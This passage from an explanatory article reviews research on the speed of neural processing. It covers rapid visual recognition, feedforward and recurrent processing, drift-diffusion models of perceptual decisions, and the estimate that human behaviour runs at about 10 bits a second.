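The speed of neurons doesn't directly determine the pace of these larger steps. If each takes 300 ms, as a quick act of recognition might, an hour of thinking can hold up to 12,000 of them, each containing about 30 neural steps. Schoner (2019) argues that the patterns of activity behind thoughts and actions change more slowly than the neurons that produce them. In his framework, neurons that strongly excite one another can keep a pattern steady long after the input that started it has ended. A train of thought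 moves on when one pattern replaces another, and the time this takes depends on the whole network.

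## How quickly the visual system recognizes an object

The hundred-step argument puts an upper limit on the number of steps in a quick response, but it can't show how many the brain uses. To find out, researchers have to separate the time a person spends recognizing something from the time spent choosing and making a movement. They have made the most progress with vision, because they can flash a picture at an exact moment and look for the first sign that the brain responds differently to different kinds of pictures.

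### Spotting an animal

Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, showed participants photographs they had never seen before, each for 20 ms. Participants released a button if the photograph contained an animal and kept holding it if not (a go/no-go task). They were right 94% of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 ms, according to Delorme, Richard and Fabre-Thorpe (2000), in *Ultra-Rapid Categorisation of natural scenes does not rely on colour cues*.

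The 445 ms include the time taken to decide and move, so Thorpe, Fize and Marlot also recorded event-related potentials, which are scalp voltages averaged over many trials so that activity unrelated to the picture cancels out. About 150 ms after the photograph appeared, the voltage at the front of the head became more negative on trials without an animal than on trials with one. The brain can't treat the two kinds of trial differently until it has information that tells them apart, so the researchers concluded that the visual processing for this task takes less than 150 ms.

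Practice doesn't shorten recognition time. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on one set of photographs for three weeks. Afterward, the participants sorted new photographs as fast as the familiar ones, which suggests that recognition has a fixed number of stages that learning can't remove.

Color makes little difference to how quickly or accurately people recognize animals in photographs. Delorme and colleagues mixed color and black-and-white photographs of animals, and ten people were right on 96% of the color ones and 93% of the black-and-white ones, with no reliable difference in speed. Color signals reach the visual cortex about 20 ms after the fastest signals, so the quickest responses may not depend on color. Macaques do the same kind of task even faster than people, with a median reaction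 time of 290 ms and close to 90% correct.

### What the early signal means

Photographs of animals differ from photographs of landscapes and buildings in simple ways, such as contrast, and an average over hundreds of trials will show these differences. In 2003 Johnson and Olshausen argued that the 150 ms signal might reflect only these differences. They proposed counting a signal as a sign of recognition only if its timing varies with the person's reaction time.

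VanRullen (2008), in *The power of the feed-forward sweep*, describes an experiment that tests the first part of this objection. Sixteen people responded only to animals in one block of trials and only to vehicles in the next, so each photograph was sometimes a target and sometimes not. Comparing the brain's responses to the same photographs in both roles removes any physical difference between the images. The responses still separated at about 150 ms.

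This rules out a signal that comes from the pictures alone, but the participants knew in advance what to look for. *Top-down modulation of visual processing and knowledge after 250 ms supports object constancy of category decisions* argues that this knowledge turns the task into a visual search. The visual system is already set to respond to features typical of the category, so a match could trigger a response before the person recognizes a particular object. On this view, 150 ms is long enough to notice something animal-like, and full recognition comes later.

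### Faster answers from the eyes

People can move their eyes sooner than their hands. In *Ultra-rapid object detection with saccadic eye movements*, Kirchner and Thorpe (2006) showed 15 people two photographs at once for 20 ms, one on each side, and asked them to look toward the one with an animal. They were right 90% of the time, with a median reaction time of 228 ms.

The fastest responses are a better guide to visual processing time than the median, but some of them are lucky guesses. Kirchner and Thorpe therefore sorted the responses into 10 ms intervals and looked for the first one in which correct eye movements significantly outnumbered wrong ones. They found it at around 120 ms. Preparing an eye movement takes about 20 to 25 ms, which leaves 95 to 100 ms for visual processing. When participants only had to look at a single picture, the earliest responses came on average 47.5 ms sooner,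 so finding the animal added less than 50 ms.

Eight of the 15 people reached reliable performance by 150 ms, while one needed 230 ms. The faster participants tended to make more mistakes.

Kirchner and Thorpe checked whether viewers could have used simple cues to pick out the animal photographs. The 20 animal photographs and 20 others that they showed repeatedly differed on several of 13 simple measures, including contrast. When they dropped half of each set so that the remaining photographs didn't differ on any of the 13, accuracy stayed at about 90% and the median response time at 230 ms. Those measures therefore can't explain the result, though some more complicated feature might.

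These eye movements also weaken Johnson and Olshausen's objection. The eyes can be moving toward the animal before the 150 ms signal appears, so the brain must have useful information by then, whatever the signal means. Kirchner and Thorpe suspect that the signal comes after the first pass of visual processing.

Crouzet, Kirchner and Thorpe (2010), in *Fast saccades towards faces*, found that people reliably made saccades, or quick jumps of the eyes, toward faces even sooner, after 100 to 110 ms. Participants couldn't fully control these movements, and their eyes tended to jump to the face even when they were supposed to look at a vehicle. This looks more like a built-in or well-practiced bias than a decision about what the picture shows.

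Faces and animals may be special cases. In *Animal Detection Precedes Access to Scene Category*, people needed about 160 ms to tell whether a scene was natural or man-made, but they detected animals 30 to 40 ms sooner, so they can't have inferred from the setting that an animal was likely. None of the standard feedforward models tested could explain the difference.

### The feedforward sweep

When a picture appears, activity spreads from the eye through a series of visual areas. The feedforward sweep is the first wave of this activity, before signals from later areas can return and change it. Physiologists follow the sweep by recording from single neurons and noting when each first responds to a flash.

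Signals travel from the eye through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex, V1, at the back of the head. One route then leads through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex, where many neurons respond to whole objects or faces. *Adventures into terra incognita* (Kreiman, 2018) gives latencies that Schmolesky and colleagues measured in anesthetized macaques in 1998. The latency for the inferior temporal cortex comes from other recordings, cited in *Speed of feedforward and recurrent processing in multilayer networks of integrate-and-fire neurons* (Panzeri, Rolls and colleagues, 2001).

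| Area | What drives its neurons | Average first response | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thalamus, fast pathway | spots of light and dark | 33 ms | 4 ms |
| V1 | edges at particular angles | 66 ms | 11 ms |
| V2 | edges, including illusory ones | 82 ms | 21 ms |
| V4 | color and more complex shapes | 104 ms | 23 ms |
| Inferior temporal cortex | objects and faces | 80 to 110 ms | not given |

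Average response latency rises by 38 ms over the two stages from V1 to V4, or 19 ms per stage. Kreiman puts the typical delay at about 15 ms per stage. Panzeri and colleagues estimate about 10 ms per stage, based on recordings in which V1 responds at about 40 ms. These figures are at or somewhat above the usual estimate for a neural step.

The areas don't respond strictly one after another. First responses in V1 ranged from 30 to 70 ms, so the fastest cells in V2 can fire before the slowest in V1. The frontal eye field, an area at the front of the brain that helps direct the eyes, responded at 75 ms on average, before V4. *Non-invasive mapping of the temporal processing hierarchy in the human visual cortex* found a similar rise in latencies in people, and also cautions against interpreting it as one area simply following another.

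Human neurons respond later than macaque neurons. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* reports a typical first response at about 139 ms in single neurons of the human fusiform gyrus, an object-sensitive region on the underside of the temporal lobe. In other temporal regions, responses began at 147 to 159 ms.

By then, the fastest eye movements toward an animal are already under way. These movements must depend on unusually fast cells or on earlier visual areas. Kirchner and Thorpe suggest, in what they call a provocative hypothesis, that information from V4 or below might be enough and might reach the eye-movement system by a direct route.

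### One spike per neuron

VanRullen counts up to ten synaptic stages between the retina and the highest visual areas in the temporal lobe. If neurons there first respond after about 100 ms, as in macaques, each stage has only 10 to 20 ms. Most neurons can fire at most one spike in that time, too few to signal a firing rate.

One solution is a timing code like Maass's, except that it uses only the order in which neurons fire. The order reflects how well each neuron's preferred feature matches the picture. Ten neurons that each fire or stay silent can form 1,024 patterns. If all ten fire and the next stage can detect the order, there are more than 3.6 million possible orders.

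VanRullen and Thorpe built a simulated network that used this code to find faces in photographs, with each neuron firing at most once. Its first layer detected local contrast, its second edges at eight angles, its third eyes and mouths, and its fourth the right combination of eyes and mouth. The network did about as well as the best face-detection programs of its time. The researchers set the connections by hand, so the network showed that four layers of neurons can find a face with at most one spike each, but not that the brain does it this way.

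Some recordings support the idea. In *Robust encoding of natural stimuli by neuronal response sequences in monkey visual cortex*, researchers made pictures fade in over half a second or more, which stretched out the neurons' first responses. The order in which groups of neurons in V1 and V4 responded depended on the picture. If a picture appeared suddenly, the next stage of the visual system would have to read this order within a few milliseconds, which is much harder.

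The other solution is to count spikes across many neurons instead of over time, as in the populations described earlier. The brain could therefore still use a code based on firing rates, even though recognition is too fast for it to wait for one neuron's average.

Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, measured how much information about an object a brief spike count carries. They recorded from more than 300 sites in two monkeys that looked at 77 grayscale pictures from eight groups, such as faces, vehicles and food. A computer program learned a weight for each site for each group, then classified new presentations by comparing the weighted totals. With 256 sites and spikes from 100 to 300 ms after the picture appeared, it chose the right group 94% of the time.

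They then gave the program only the spikes from a single 12.5 ms interval, 125 ms after the picture appeared. Each site produced an average of 0.18 spikes in that time, or about 46 across all 256 sites. The program still picked the right group 70% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Like the program, a neuron adds up weighted inputs, so in principle one further step could read out the answer. The program lost less than 10% in accuracy when it classified objects at a new size or position, and signals from V1 wouldn't allow that.

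Hung and colleagues recorded from one site at a time and combined the recordings as though the neurons had fired independently. Correlations between neurons could make the real signal less precise, though they might also add information. The monkeys also weren't doing a recognition task, so the result shows what information is available in the temporal cortex but not whether the animal uses it.

### Pictures in rapid streams

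Another way to test the sweep is to show pictures one after another with no gap, so that each covers up the last. Psychologists call this rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP). In *The speed of sight*, Keysers, Xiao and colleagues (2001) showed macaques such streams as fast as 14 ms per picture. At that speed, 65% of the temporal-cortex neurons they recorded distinguished between pictures. Five people who tried to detect or remember pictures under similar conditions did better than chance at every speed.

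Those people could have been matching visual details. In *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013) therefore described the target only in words, such as "campfire" or "bear catching fish", and never repeated a picture. In their first experiment, 32 people saw streams of six photographs at 13, 27, 53 or 80 ms per photograph and reported whether the target had appeared. Half read the description before the stream and half read it afterward.

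Both groups did better than chance at every speed. Reading the name first helped a good deal at 80 ms per picture but not at all at 13 ms. People who said they had seen the target also chose it over another picture with the same description 73% of the time, while those who had missed it were at chance.

Potter and colleagues argue that people's ability to recognize pictures shown in a sequence at 13 ms each favors a purely feedforward account. By one estimate, a signal needs at least 50 ms to travel up through several visual areas and back. By then, three more pictures have arrived, and the early areas no longer hold the first one. If people still recognize it, a single forward pass seems to be enough.

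Maguire and Howe (2016), in *Failure to detect meaning in RSVP at 27 ms per picture*, doubted that the pictures in the 13 ms experiment had masked one another well enough. A photograph with large plain areas does little to erase the one before it, so traces of the target may have stayed in the visual system for longer than 13 ms. When they repeated the experiment with stronger masks between the pictures, they found no evidence that people could detect meaning at 27 ms per picture.

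A strong mask may also disrupt the forward signal, so this failure doesn't prove that recognition needs feedback. Potter and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which a texture mask followed each photograph. People detected animals better than chance when the mask came 12 ms after the photograph, but not at 6 ms. But that task is easier than matching a picture to a phrase. People can probably get some meaning from a brief glimpse, although the 13 ms figure depends on how well the pictures masked one another.

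Recognizing a picture takes longer than the shortest exposure that allows it, whatever that exposure turns out to be. Six pictures at 13 ms each last only 78 ms, so the stream is over before the first picture has had much effect on the temporal cortex. Several pictures are therefore moving through the visual areas at once. The streams measure throughput, and the latency for each picture is still 100 ms or more.

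### When one pass is not enough

Most connections between visual areas run in both directions, and neurons within an area also excite one another. Neuroscientists call activity along these backward and sideways connections recurrent. In *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, Lamme and Roelfsema (2000) argue that the feedforward sweep quickly groups the combinations of features for which the brain already has dedicated wiring. They think a person often needs recurrent activity to attend to an object's features as a group and become aware of it.

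An experiment by VanRullen and Christof Koch supports the distinction. People pressed a button for the letter P and not for B or R. On some trials a P appeared for 26 ms and a B or R then replaced it for another 26 ms, so participants consciously saw only the second letter. Their earliest correct responses, at around 290 ms, were as frequent as when the P was plainly visible. The second letter began to have an effect about 25 ms later, but the responses did not fully match what people saw until after 415 ms. Information about the P had travelled far enough ahead of information about the second letter to trigger a response, but it never reached awareness. Potter and colleagues, by contrast, think a single pass can produce conscious detection.

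The visual system takes longer to recognize some pictures than others. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, found hundreds of photographs that monkeys and people recognize but that purely feedforward artificial networks get wrong. In the monkeys' temporal cortex, enough information to identify the object emerged about 30 ms later for these photographs than for others that the animals recognized equally well. Very deep feedforward networks and shallower networks with loops both predicted these late responses better than ordinary feedforward networks did. Sending a signal around a loop can therefore add serial depth, as extra layers do.

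Partly hidden objects take longer still to recognize. *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away* reviews recordings in which object-specific responses emerged 50 to 100 ms later when part of the object was covered. A mask shown soon after the picture also impairs recognition of partly hidden objects more than recognition of fully visible ones, as one would expect if recognizing partly hidden objects depends on recurrent activity that the mask interrupts.

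*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* reports an experiment that used masks to separate feedforward from recurrent activity in people, measured with brain-wave recordings and brain scans. Recurrent effects began at about 100 ms in early visual areas. They appeared in an object-selective area further along at about 175 ms and again at about 300 ms, and made its activity more like that of the later layers of an artificial network. The first effects came early enough to overlap with the feedforward sweep, so recurrent processing begins before the sweep ends.

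Loops within an area can operate even when the delay between areas is short. Panzeri and colleagues simulated four layers of leaky neurons like those described earlier. With forward connections only, information about the input took 5 ms per layer to arrive. When neurons within each layer could also excite one another through connections that stored learned patterns, processing took about 15 ms per layer, and the network handled noisy input much better. The loops were this quick because some cells were already close to threshold. The 10 to 19 ms per area measured in macaques is long enough for some recurrence within each area, but not for signals to travel up and down the whole series of areas.

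### How many stages

These times allow a rough estimate of the number of sequential stages. The estimates in the table assume that a signal takes 50 ms to get from the eye to the cortex, as in the hundred-step budget, and that each later stage takes 10 to 15 ms. For eye movements, they exclude the 20 to 25 ms spent preparing the movement.

| Task or picture | Time for visual processing | Stages in cortex |
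|---|---|---|
| Earliest eye movements toward a face | 75 to 90 ms | 2 to 4 |
| Earliest eye movements toward an animal | 95 to 100 ms | 3 to 5 |
| Brain signal separating animals from other photographs | 150 ms | 7 to 10 |
| Hard photographs (30 ms later) | 180 ms | 9 to 13 |
| Partly hidden objects (50 to 100 ms later) | 200 to 250 ms | 10 to 20 |

The last two rows are the least certain, because they add delays from other experiments, some of them on monkeys, to a human time. The third row fits the anatomy fairly well, since Hung and colleagues count at least eight synapses between the retina and the front of the temporal cortex, and some of those synapses come before the cortex.

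The first two rows describe the quickest responses of the quickest people to pictures with a known target. Three to five stages are enough to send the eyes toward an animal more often than not, but there is little reason to think they are enough to tell a dog from a wolf. About ten stages seem to be enough to recognize a familiar kind of object in a clear photograph, with little or no feedback between distant brain areas. An object that is hard to make out may take twice as many stages, some of which use the same neurons again. That is about half of the 40 steps that fit into a half-second response.

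## Why decisions take longer than recognition

The brain can tell that a clear photograph shows an animal after about 150 ms of processing, but a monkey that has to choose which way a cloud of dots is drifting may take 800 ms. The choice takes longer because no single glimpse of the dots is reliable enough to decide on, so the monkey has to add up many of them, a process called evidence accumulation. *The Effects of Evidence Bounds on Decision-Making* gives the example of a driver approaching a traffic light. In clear weather the color is obvious, but in fog the driver needs longer and sometimes gets it wrong.

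### The drift-diffusion model

The standard mathematical description of this process is the drift-diffusion model. Suppose an observer has to decide whether something is moving up or down, and it is in fact moving up. The observer keeps a running total of the evidence, x, which starts at zero. Evidence for "up" raises the total and evidence for "down" lowers it. Over a short time dt, the total changes by

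dx = v dt + σ dW

Here v is the drift, the average rate at which evidence for the correct answer builds up, σ is the strength of the noise, and dW is a random change with mean zero and variance dt. The observer answers "up" when the total reaches a bound at A and "down" when it reaches −A.

Watching for longer helps because the drift adds up faster than the noise. After t seconds, the drift has contributed vt. The noise partly cancels itself out, so it has typically contributed about σ√t in either direction. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about v√t/σ, and watching four times as long doubles it. Averaging over neurons improves precision by the same square-root rule.

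The accuracy follows from the quantity e^(−2vx/σ²), whose average stays constant because the drift lowers it by exactly as much as the noise raises it. It equals 1 at the start, where x is zero, so its average must still be 1 when the total reaches a bound. If the observer is right with probability P, then

P e^(−2Av/σ²) + (1 − P) e^(2Av/σ²) = 1

and solving for P gives

accuracy = 1/(1 + e^(−2Av/σ²))

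On average, the total finishes at A(2P − 1). The noise averages out to zero, so the drift alone must account for that distance, which takes A(2P − 1)/v. Putting in the formula for accuracy gives

mean decision time = (A/v) tanh(Av/σ²)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 toward 1. The table shows the results when v and σ are both 1 and time is in seconds.

| Bound A | Correct answers | Mean decision time |
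|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.23 s |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| 2 | 98% | 1.93 s |

A higher bound makes the observer more accurate but slower, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy tradeoff. Each gain in accuracy takes more time than the last. Going from 73% to 88% takes an extra half second, and the next ten points take more than a second.

Stopping at a bound is more efficient than watching for a fixed time. An observer who always watched for 0.76 s and then picked the likelier answer would be right only 81% of the time, and would need about 1.4 s to reach 88%. The bound lets the observer stop early when the evidence happens to be clear and use the time saved on harder cases.

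### Moving dots and the parietal cortex

Neuroscientists often test the model by showing dots on a screen, some moving together in one direction while the rest move at random. The percentage that move together, called the coherence, sets the difficulty. *The Influence of Spatiotemporal Structure of Noisy Stimuli in Decision Making* explains that neurons in the middle temporal area (MT) respond to motion and supply the evidence. Areas that help direct the eyes, including the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) in the parietal cortex, appear to add it up.

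Jamie Roitman and Michael Shadlen published the best-known recordings from LIP in 2002. Two monkeys watched moving dots with coherences from 0 to 51.2% and reported the direction by looking at one of two targets. *Dynamic Excitatory and Inhibitory Gain Modulation Can Produce Flexible, Robust and Optimal* describes two versions of the task: in one, the dots stayed on until the monkey moved its eyes, and in the other, the monkey watched for a second and then waited for a cue before responding. When the monkeys chose when to respond, they took about 400 ms on average at the highest coherence, where they were nearly always right, and about 800 ms at the lowest.

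The researchers also recorded from 54 neurons in LIP. Each fires most when the monkey is about to look at a particular part of the screen, so the researchers put one of the two targets there. About 200 ms after the dots appeared, the firing rate began to climb if the monkey was going to choose that target and to fall if it was going to choose the other. *Neural correlates and neural computations in posterior parietal cortex during perceptual decision-making* notes that stronger motion produced steeper ramps, and that the rate reached the same level regardless of motion strength just before the monkey looked at the target. One would expect the same of a running total that triggers a choice when it reaches a bound.

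The model also explains why the monkeys still made a choice when the coherence was zero. With no drift, noise alone eventually carries the total to one of the bounds. This takes A²/σ² seconds on average, or one second when A and σ both equal 1.

### Ramps or jumps

In 2015 Kenneth Latimer, Jonathan Pillow and colleagues argued that the ramps might come from averaging. If a neuron's firing rate jumps from low to high at a moment that varies from 200 to 800 ms between trials, the average over many trials climbs smoothly for 600 ms, even though the rate jumps on every trial. They fitted a ramp model and a jump model to 40 LIP neurons, and the jump model fitted about three quarters of them better. Shadlen and colleagues replied that this conclusion depended on unsupported assumptions about when the monkeys were accumulating evidence.

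Recording one neuron can't answer the question in a single trial. At 30 spikes a second, it produces about three spikes in 100 ms, give or take nearly two by chance. A hundred similar neurons produce about 300, give or take 17, which is enough to follow a ramp as it happens. But LIP neurons that respond to the same part of the screen aren't grouped together, which made it hard to record from many at once, according to *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates*.

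Newer electrodes with hundreds of recording sites have made it possible to track a single decision as it forms. Steinemann, Stine and colleagues recorded from many LIP neurons at once while monkeys judged moving dots (*Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision*, 2024). Talluri and Nienborg conclude in *Tracking the evolution of a single choice* (2024) that these recordings support drift-diffusion as the process behind individual decisions.

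The ramping and jumping accounts may be right about different things. *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* points out that the activity of a population can ramp even if its individual neurons jump. *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions* combines the accounts differently, in a model of neurons recorded while rats listened to clicks and chose left or right. Each neuron in the model has one weight for the running total before the total reaches the bound and another weight afterward. A neuron with a small first weight and a large second one appears to jump when the rat commits to a choice, while a neuron with a large first weight ramps.

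### Whether the choice depends on LIP

Neural activity that tracks a decision doesn't necessarily cause it. In 2016 Leor Katz and colleagues silenced LIP with a drug and found that monkeys judged the dots about as well as before, whereas silencing MT badly impaired their judgments. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* cites this result as evidence that LIP may only receive the decision from elsewhere.

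*Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated at two timescales*, a later study of four monkeys, offers an explanation. Silencing LIP on one side of the brain biased the monkeys' choices, but the bias faded within a session while the drug was still working, and it weakened over successive sessions, apparently because other areas took over. An experimenter who tested the monkeys late enough would therefore find no effect.

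The superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps launch eye movements, may be where the bound takes effect. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that silencing it slowed monkeys' responses, especially when the motion was weak. When the motion was weakest, the added delay was about five times as long as the delay in a simple eye movement, so slow eye movements can't explain it. A higher bound would produce this pattern.

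*A conflict between spatial selection and evidence accumulation in area LIP* reports that, under time pressure, monkeys became more accurate as they saw more of the motion, but the LIP signal that picked out their chosen target became weaker. LIP may therefore direct attention as well as track evidence, and its activity does not reflect only the running total of evidence. Researchers have also separated the moment of decision from its content by having monkeys look at a neutral target to stop the moving dots and only then report their direction. The 3,566 LIP neurons they recorded carried distinct but coordinated representations of the decision process.

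### Urgency

An urgency signal pushes the observer toward a choice more strongly as time passes, whatever the evidence. Adding one has the same effect as moving the two bounds closer together during the trial.

*A neural mechanism of speed-accuracy tradeoff in macaque area LIP* reports recordings from 70 neurons, half while the monkeys were working for speed and half while they were working for accuracy. The neurons reached about the same level of activity before a choice in both conditions. When the monkeys were working for speed, the neurons were more active from the start, regardless of the evidence, so it took less evidence to bring them to that level.

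In 2009, Paul Cisek and colleagues proposed a model in which the brain averages the evidence over only a short recent period and multiplies the result by a growing urgency signal. Weak evidence takes longer to reach the bound because it needs more urgency, even though the brain hardly accumulates anything. Experiments using moving dots of constant strength can't easily distinguish this model from drift-diffusion, since both predict slow choices when the motion is weak.

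In 2015, Guy Hawkins and colleagues compared fixed bounds with bounds that close in over time, using data from people and monkeys. They reported that fixed bounds fit the data better overall, though results varied between experiments, perhaps because the observers had different amounts of practice. Urgency probably explains part of how long some observers, particularly highly trained monkeys, take to decide, but it doesn't remove the advantage of collecting more evidence.

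### Recordings across the whole brain

Brain-wide recordings show that activity related to a choice appears in many places besides LIP. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) presents the International Brain Laboratory's recordings of 621,733 neurons in mice that turned a wheel to show on which side they saw a pattern. According to *Inpainting the Neural Picture*, the data cover 279 brain areas in 139 mice, studied by 12 labs using the same procedure. Signals about the pattern first appeared in the visual areas. Activity then ramped up in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain that also reflected the choice, and activity tied to the coming movement appeared nearly everywhere.

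Some of this activity may come from the movement itself. In *Brain-wide analysis reveals movement encoding structured across and within brain areas*, Wang, Kurgyis and colleagues (2025) used video of mice making decisions to predict the activity of more than 50,000 neurons. Movement-related signals were stronger in areas closer to the muscles. A ramp in such an area could reflect a mouse starting to shift its posture as well as evidence building up. In *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication underlying flexible sensorimotor sequences*, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded through 3,072 channels at once in mice trained to lick in complex patterns, and traced when and where signals about the next movement emerged across more than 20 regions.

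These experiments used mice, which have no close equivalent of LIP, an area in the monkey's well-practiced eye-movement circuit. Even so, the results make it less likely that a single area holds the running total in any animal.

### What sets the pace

A leaky neuron with a time constant of 15 ms loses most of its input within 50 ms. It can't hold a running total for half a second on its own, but a network can if its neurons excite one another through slow NMDA currents. Xiao-Jing Wang simulated such a network with 2,000 neurons, and it reproduced much of what monkeys do when they judge moving dots.

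But slow components alone can't explain why hard decisions take so long. The monkeys used the same neurons at every coherence, yet they took twice as long when the motion was weak. Neurons of the same kind can support very fast decisions when the evidence is clear. *Fast Coding of Orientation in Primary Visual Cortex* cites a minimum processing time of about 30 ms for a monkey's visual decision. Archerfish, which shoot down insects with a jet of water and race to where the insects will fall, can choose their direction in as little as 40 ms. *Learning and cognition in highspeed decision making* reports that the fish show no speed–accuracy tradeoff.

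The formulas make the dependence explicit. Accuracy depends only on the combination Av/σ², which we can call k. Replacing A with kσ²/v in the formula for the decision time gives

mean decision time = (σ²/v²) × k tanh k

For a fixed accuracy, k is fixed, so the time depends only on how noisy the evidence is compared with its drift, not on the length of a neural step. At 88% correct, k is 1 and the time is 0.76 σ²/v². Doubling the drift cuts the decision time to a quarter.

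Faster hardware would therefore help less than one might expect. In an 800 ms choice, the monkey spends about 300 ms getting the motion signal to LIP and launching the eye movement, and the remaining 500 ms accumulating evidence. A machine a million times faster could make the 300 ms negligible. But if it received the same noisy evidence at the same rate, it would still need 500 ms to be equally accurate, so it would be only 1.6 times as fast as the monkey.

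The calculation changes if some of the noise arises inside the brain. The random dots contribute noise that no observer can avoid, but neurons add more. If each source supplied half of σ², a machine without internal noise would need 250 ms instead of 500 ms. Better sensors, more parallel units or faster units could all help achieve this. Deciding in less than 250 ms at the same accuracy would require better evidence.

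This limit also applies only to evidence that arrives in real time. A machine with a recording of the dots could read the whole file at once and process it as fast as its circuits allowed. A person who sped up the recording would soon reach the limits of the eye.

### One choice at a time

Even when the evidence is clear, a decision can be delayed because people have trouble making two choices at once. If a tone calls for one response and a light soon after calls for another, the response to the light comes later than it would if the light appeared alone. The closer together the two signals are, the longer the delay. Psychologists call this the psychological refractory period, which is unrelated to the refractory period of a neuron.

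The usual explanation divides each task into perception, choosing a response, and movement. Perception and movement for one task can overlap with any stage of the other, but only one choice can proceed at a time. Suppose perception takes 100 ms, the choice 200 ms and the movement 100 ms, so each response alone takes 400 ms. If the light comes 50 ms after the tone, the brain finishes perceiving it 150 ms after the tone, but doesn't finish the choice about the tone until 300 ms. The choice about the light has to wait 150 ms, so the response to the light takes 550 ms. If the light comes 200 ms or more after the tone, the choice about the light doesn't have to wait.

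Brain imaging supports this account. *Ultrafast fMRI reveals serial queuing of information processing during multitasking in the human brain* describes an experiment in which people did two overlapping tasks while researchers scanned their brains about five times a second. Sensory areas handled both tasks largely in parallel, but a network of frontal and parietal areas handled them one after the other. With enough practice, however, people can nearly eliminate the delay for some simple pairs of tasks.

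### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates the overall pace of human behavior at about 10 bits a second. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and a choice among N such options carries log₂ N bits.

The main example is a typist copying a manuscript. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second at five characters a word. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, far less than the number of keys suggests, so the rate is about 10 bits a second. Expert typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when copying random letters. Small differences in how hard or how long the typist presses a key don't count, because they don't change the text.

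| Task | Information | Time | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing binary digits | 1,467 bits | 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | 1 to 3.3 bits | hundreds of milliseconds | about 5 |
| Typing English | 1 bit per character | 0.1 s per character | 10 |
| Studying a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits | 5.5 s | 11.8 |
| Memorizing the order of a deck of cards | 226 bits | 12.7 s | 17.7 |
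| Reading English | 1 bit per character | 28 to 45 characters a second | 28 to 45 |

Inspecting a Rubik's cube tests only perception, since the player's hands do little during that time. Champions spend about as long studying the cube as solving it, so slow fingers can't be the main limit.

The figures vary almost tenfold, partly because researchers count redundancy differently. Speech carries about 39 bits a second if its sounds are counted, but *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites an estimate of about 13 based on words. Zheng and Meister also put listening at about 13. The value of 10 is best read as tens of bits a second at most.

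Each cone, a light receptor used for daytime vision, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so the 6 million cones in an eye can transmit about 1.6 billion. That is roughly 100 million times the information rate of behavior, but the two figures measure different things. The figure for the eye is the most its cones could transmit with ideal input. In practice, neighboring cones usually receive similar light, so their signals overlap. The figure for behavior counts only information that matters to a task.

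Even so, the gap is very large, and Zheng and Meister reject noisy neurons as the explanation. A spike carries about two bits, so a single cortical neuron firing a few times a second transmits about as much information as the whole person does. The brain also doesn't seem short of neurons. Hundreds of copies of Wang's decision network would fit into a square millimeter of cortex, and a well-known artificial network that sorted photographs into 1,000 categories used only 650,000 units. They see no reason why the brain couldn't run many such networks at once, yet even chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time.

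Averaging over time doesn't explain the typist's rate either, because a legible manuscript contains little noise. Hard perceptual choices and typing therefore seem to be slow for different reasons. Zheng and Meister suggest that brains evolved to steer an animal that can be in only one place at a time, and that thinking inherited this limit of following one path at a time. According to Scientific American, they suspect that the billions of neurons in the prefrontal cortex serve to switch between tasks and combine information from different circuits. Nobody has tested this yet.

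### Objections to the estimate

Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski objected in a published comment that the limit holds for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports their argument that movement control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Sauerbrei accepted the low figure for conscious tasks, but told The New York Times (2024) that counting the signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a "vastly higher bit rate".

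In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle puts the limit on perception and behavior in cognitive tasks at less than 50 bits a second. He has a commercial interest in the question because he runs Paradromics, which makes brain implants. His limit is at most five times Zheng and Meister's figure, and the senses would still take in information tens of millions of times faster than behavior expresses it.

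In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) makes a narrower criticism of what the estimate measures. Someone solving a Rubik's cube must coordinate muscles, adjust their grip and respond to touch on each turn, but the estimate counts only the decision about which face to turn. Jiang adds that all the measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so they leave open whether a faster stream of plans runs inside the brain.

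The estimate also can't be converted into a number of serial steps. A chess player who thinks for three minutes and then picks one of 35 legal moves has produced about 5 bits, or 0.03 bits a second. At 10 ms per step, three minutes leave time for 18,000 neural steps in a row.

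## Reaction time, inspection time and intelligence

People who respond faster to simple signals tend to score somewhat higher on intelligence tests. Psychologists have known this for decades but still disagree about why. Most of the recent evidence goes against the simplest explanation, which is that some brains run faster than others, as some processors have faster clocks, and that this speed makes people more intelligent.

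### How psychologists measure mental speed

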